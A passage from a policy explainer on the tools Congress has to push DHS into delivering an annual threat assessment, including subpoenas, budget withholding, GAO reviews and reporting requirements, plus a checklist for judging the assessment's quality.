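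A committee can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The committee could use one to demand a draft if DHS had already written it, as it had for the 2026 Homeland Threat Assessment, but a subpoena is less useful for getting a report written. An official who refused to comply could be charged with contempt of Congress, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute and might be reluctant to pursue a member of its own administration.

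Congress's strongest tool is probably to withhold part of the secretary's office budget until DHS delivers the assessment. Withholding money for travel or public relations would be better than withholding it for analysts, because cutting the analysts' budget would delay the report further. The method is slow. If DHS missed a deadline in December 2027, the next regular spending bills would cover the year starting on 1 October 2028, more than nine months later. The six committees that receive the assessment would also have to persuade the Appropriations committees to include the condition.

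GAO could investigate why the assessment was late and whether DHS had enough staff to finish it. Its findings would be public and carry more weight with both parties than a complaint from the minority, but GAO can't order DHS to act. House Democrats, citing a 2025 GAO review, report that DHS decided not to carry out the 2021 strategy against domestic terrorism because the Biden administration had issued it. The review didn't change DHS's position.

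Congress could make the reports more likely to appear by adding two short requirements to the next version of the bill. The first would require the secretary to brief the committees by a fixed date each year, whether or not the assessment was ready. A similar arrangement probably helps keep the Annual Threat Assessment on schedule, since the intelligence chiefs would find it awkward to arrive at a televised hearing without it. The second would require a public letter within 30 days of a missed deadline, giving the reason and a new date. Neither could force DHS to finish a report, but both would make it harder for the department to abandon one unnoticed.

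### How to judge an assessment

Readers could use the following checklist without access to the classified annex.

| What to check | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuality | DHS meets the deadline and posts the public version within weeks | The report is months late, or a calendar year goes uncovered |
| Stated definitions | DHS explains which individuals it covers and what it counts as one incident | Readers can't tell why DHS included one case and left out a similar one |
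| Comparable yearly counts | DHS keeps its counting rule, or recounts earlier years when it changes the rule | The total jumps and DHS doesn't discuss better detection |
| Separation of use from effect | DHS describes what the AI supplied and whether it made a difference | DHS treats any use of a chatbot as proof that it helped |
| Admitted gaps | DHS names agencies that sent nothing and estimates how much it may have missed | DHS reports "no incidents" as if that meant no danger |
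| Follow-up on past recommendations | DHS lists last year's recommendations and what it did about each | The same recommendations return without comment |

Two of these tests, yearly counts and follow-up, would not apply until the second assessment. The definitions would matter most in the first, because every later comparison would depend on them.
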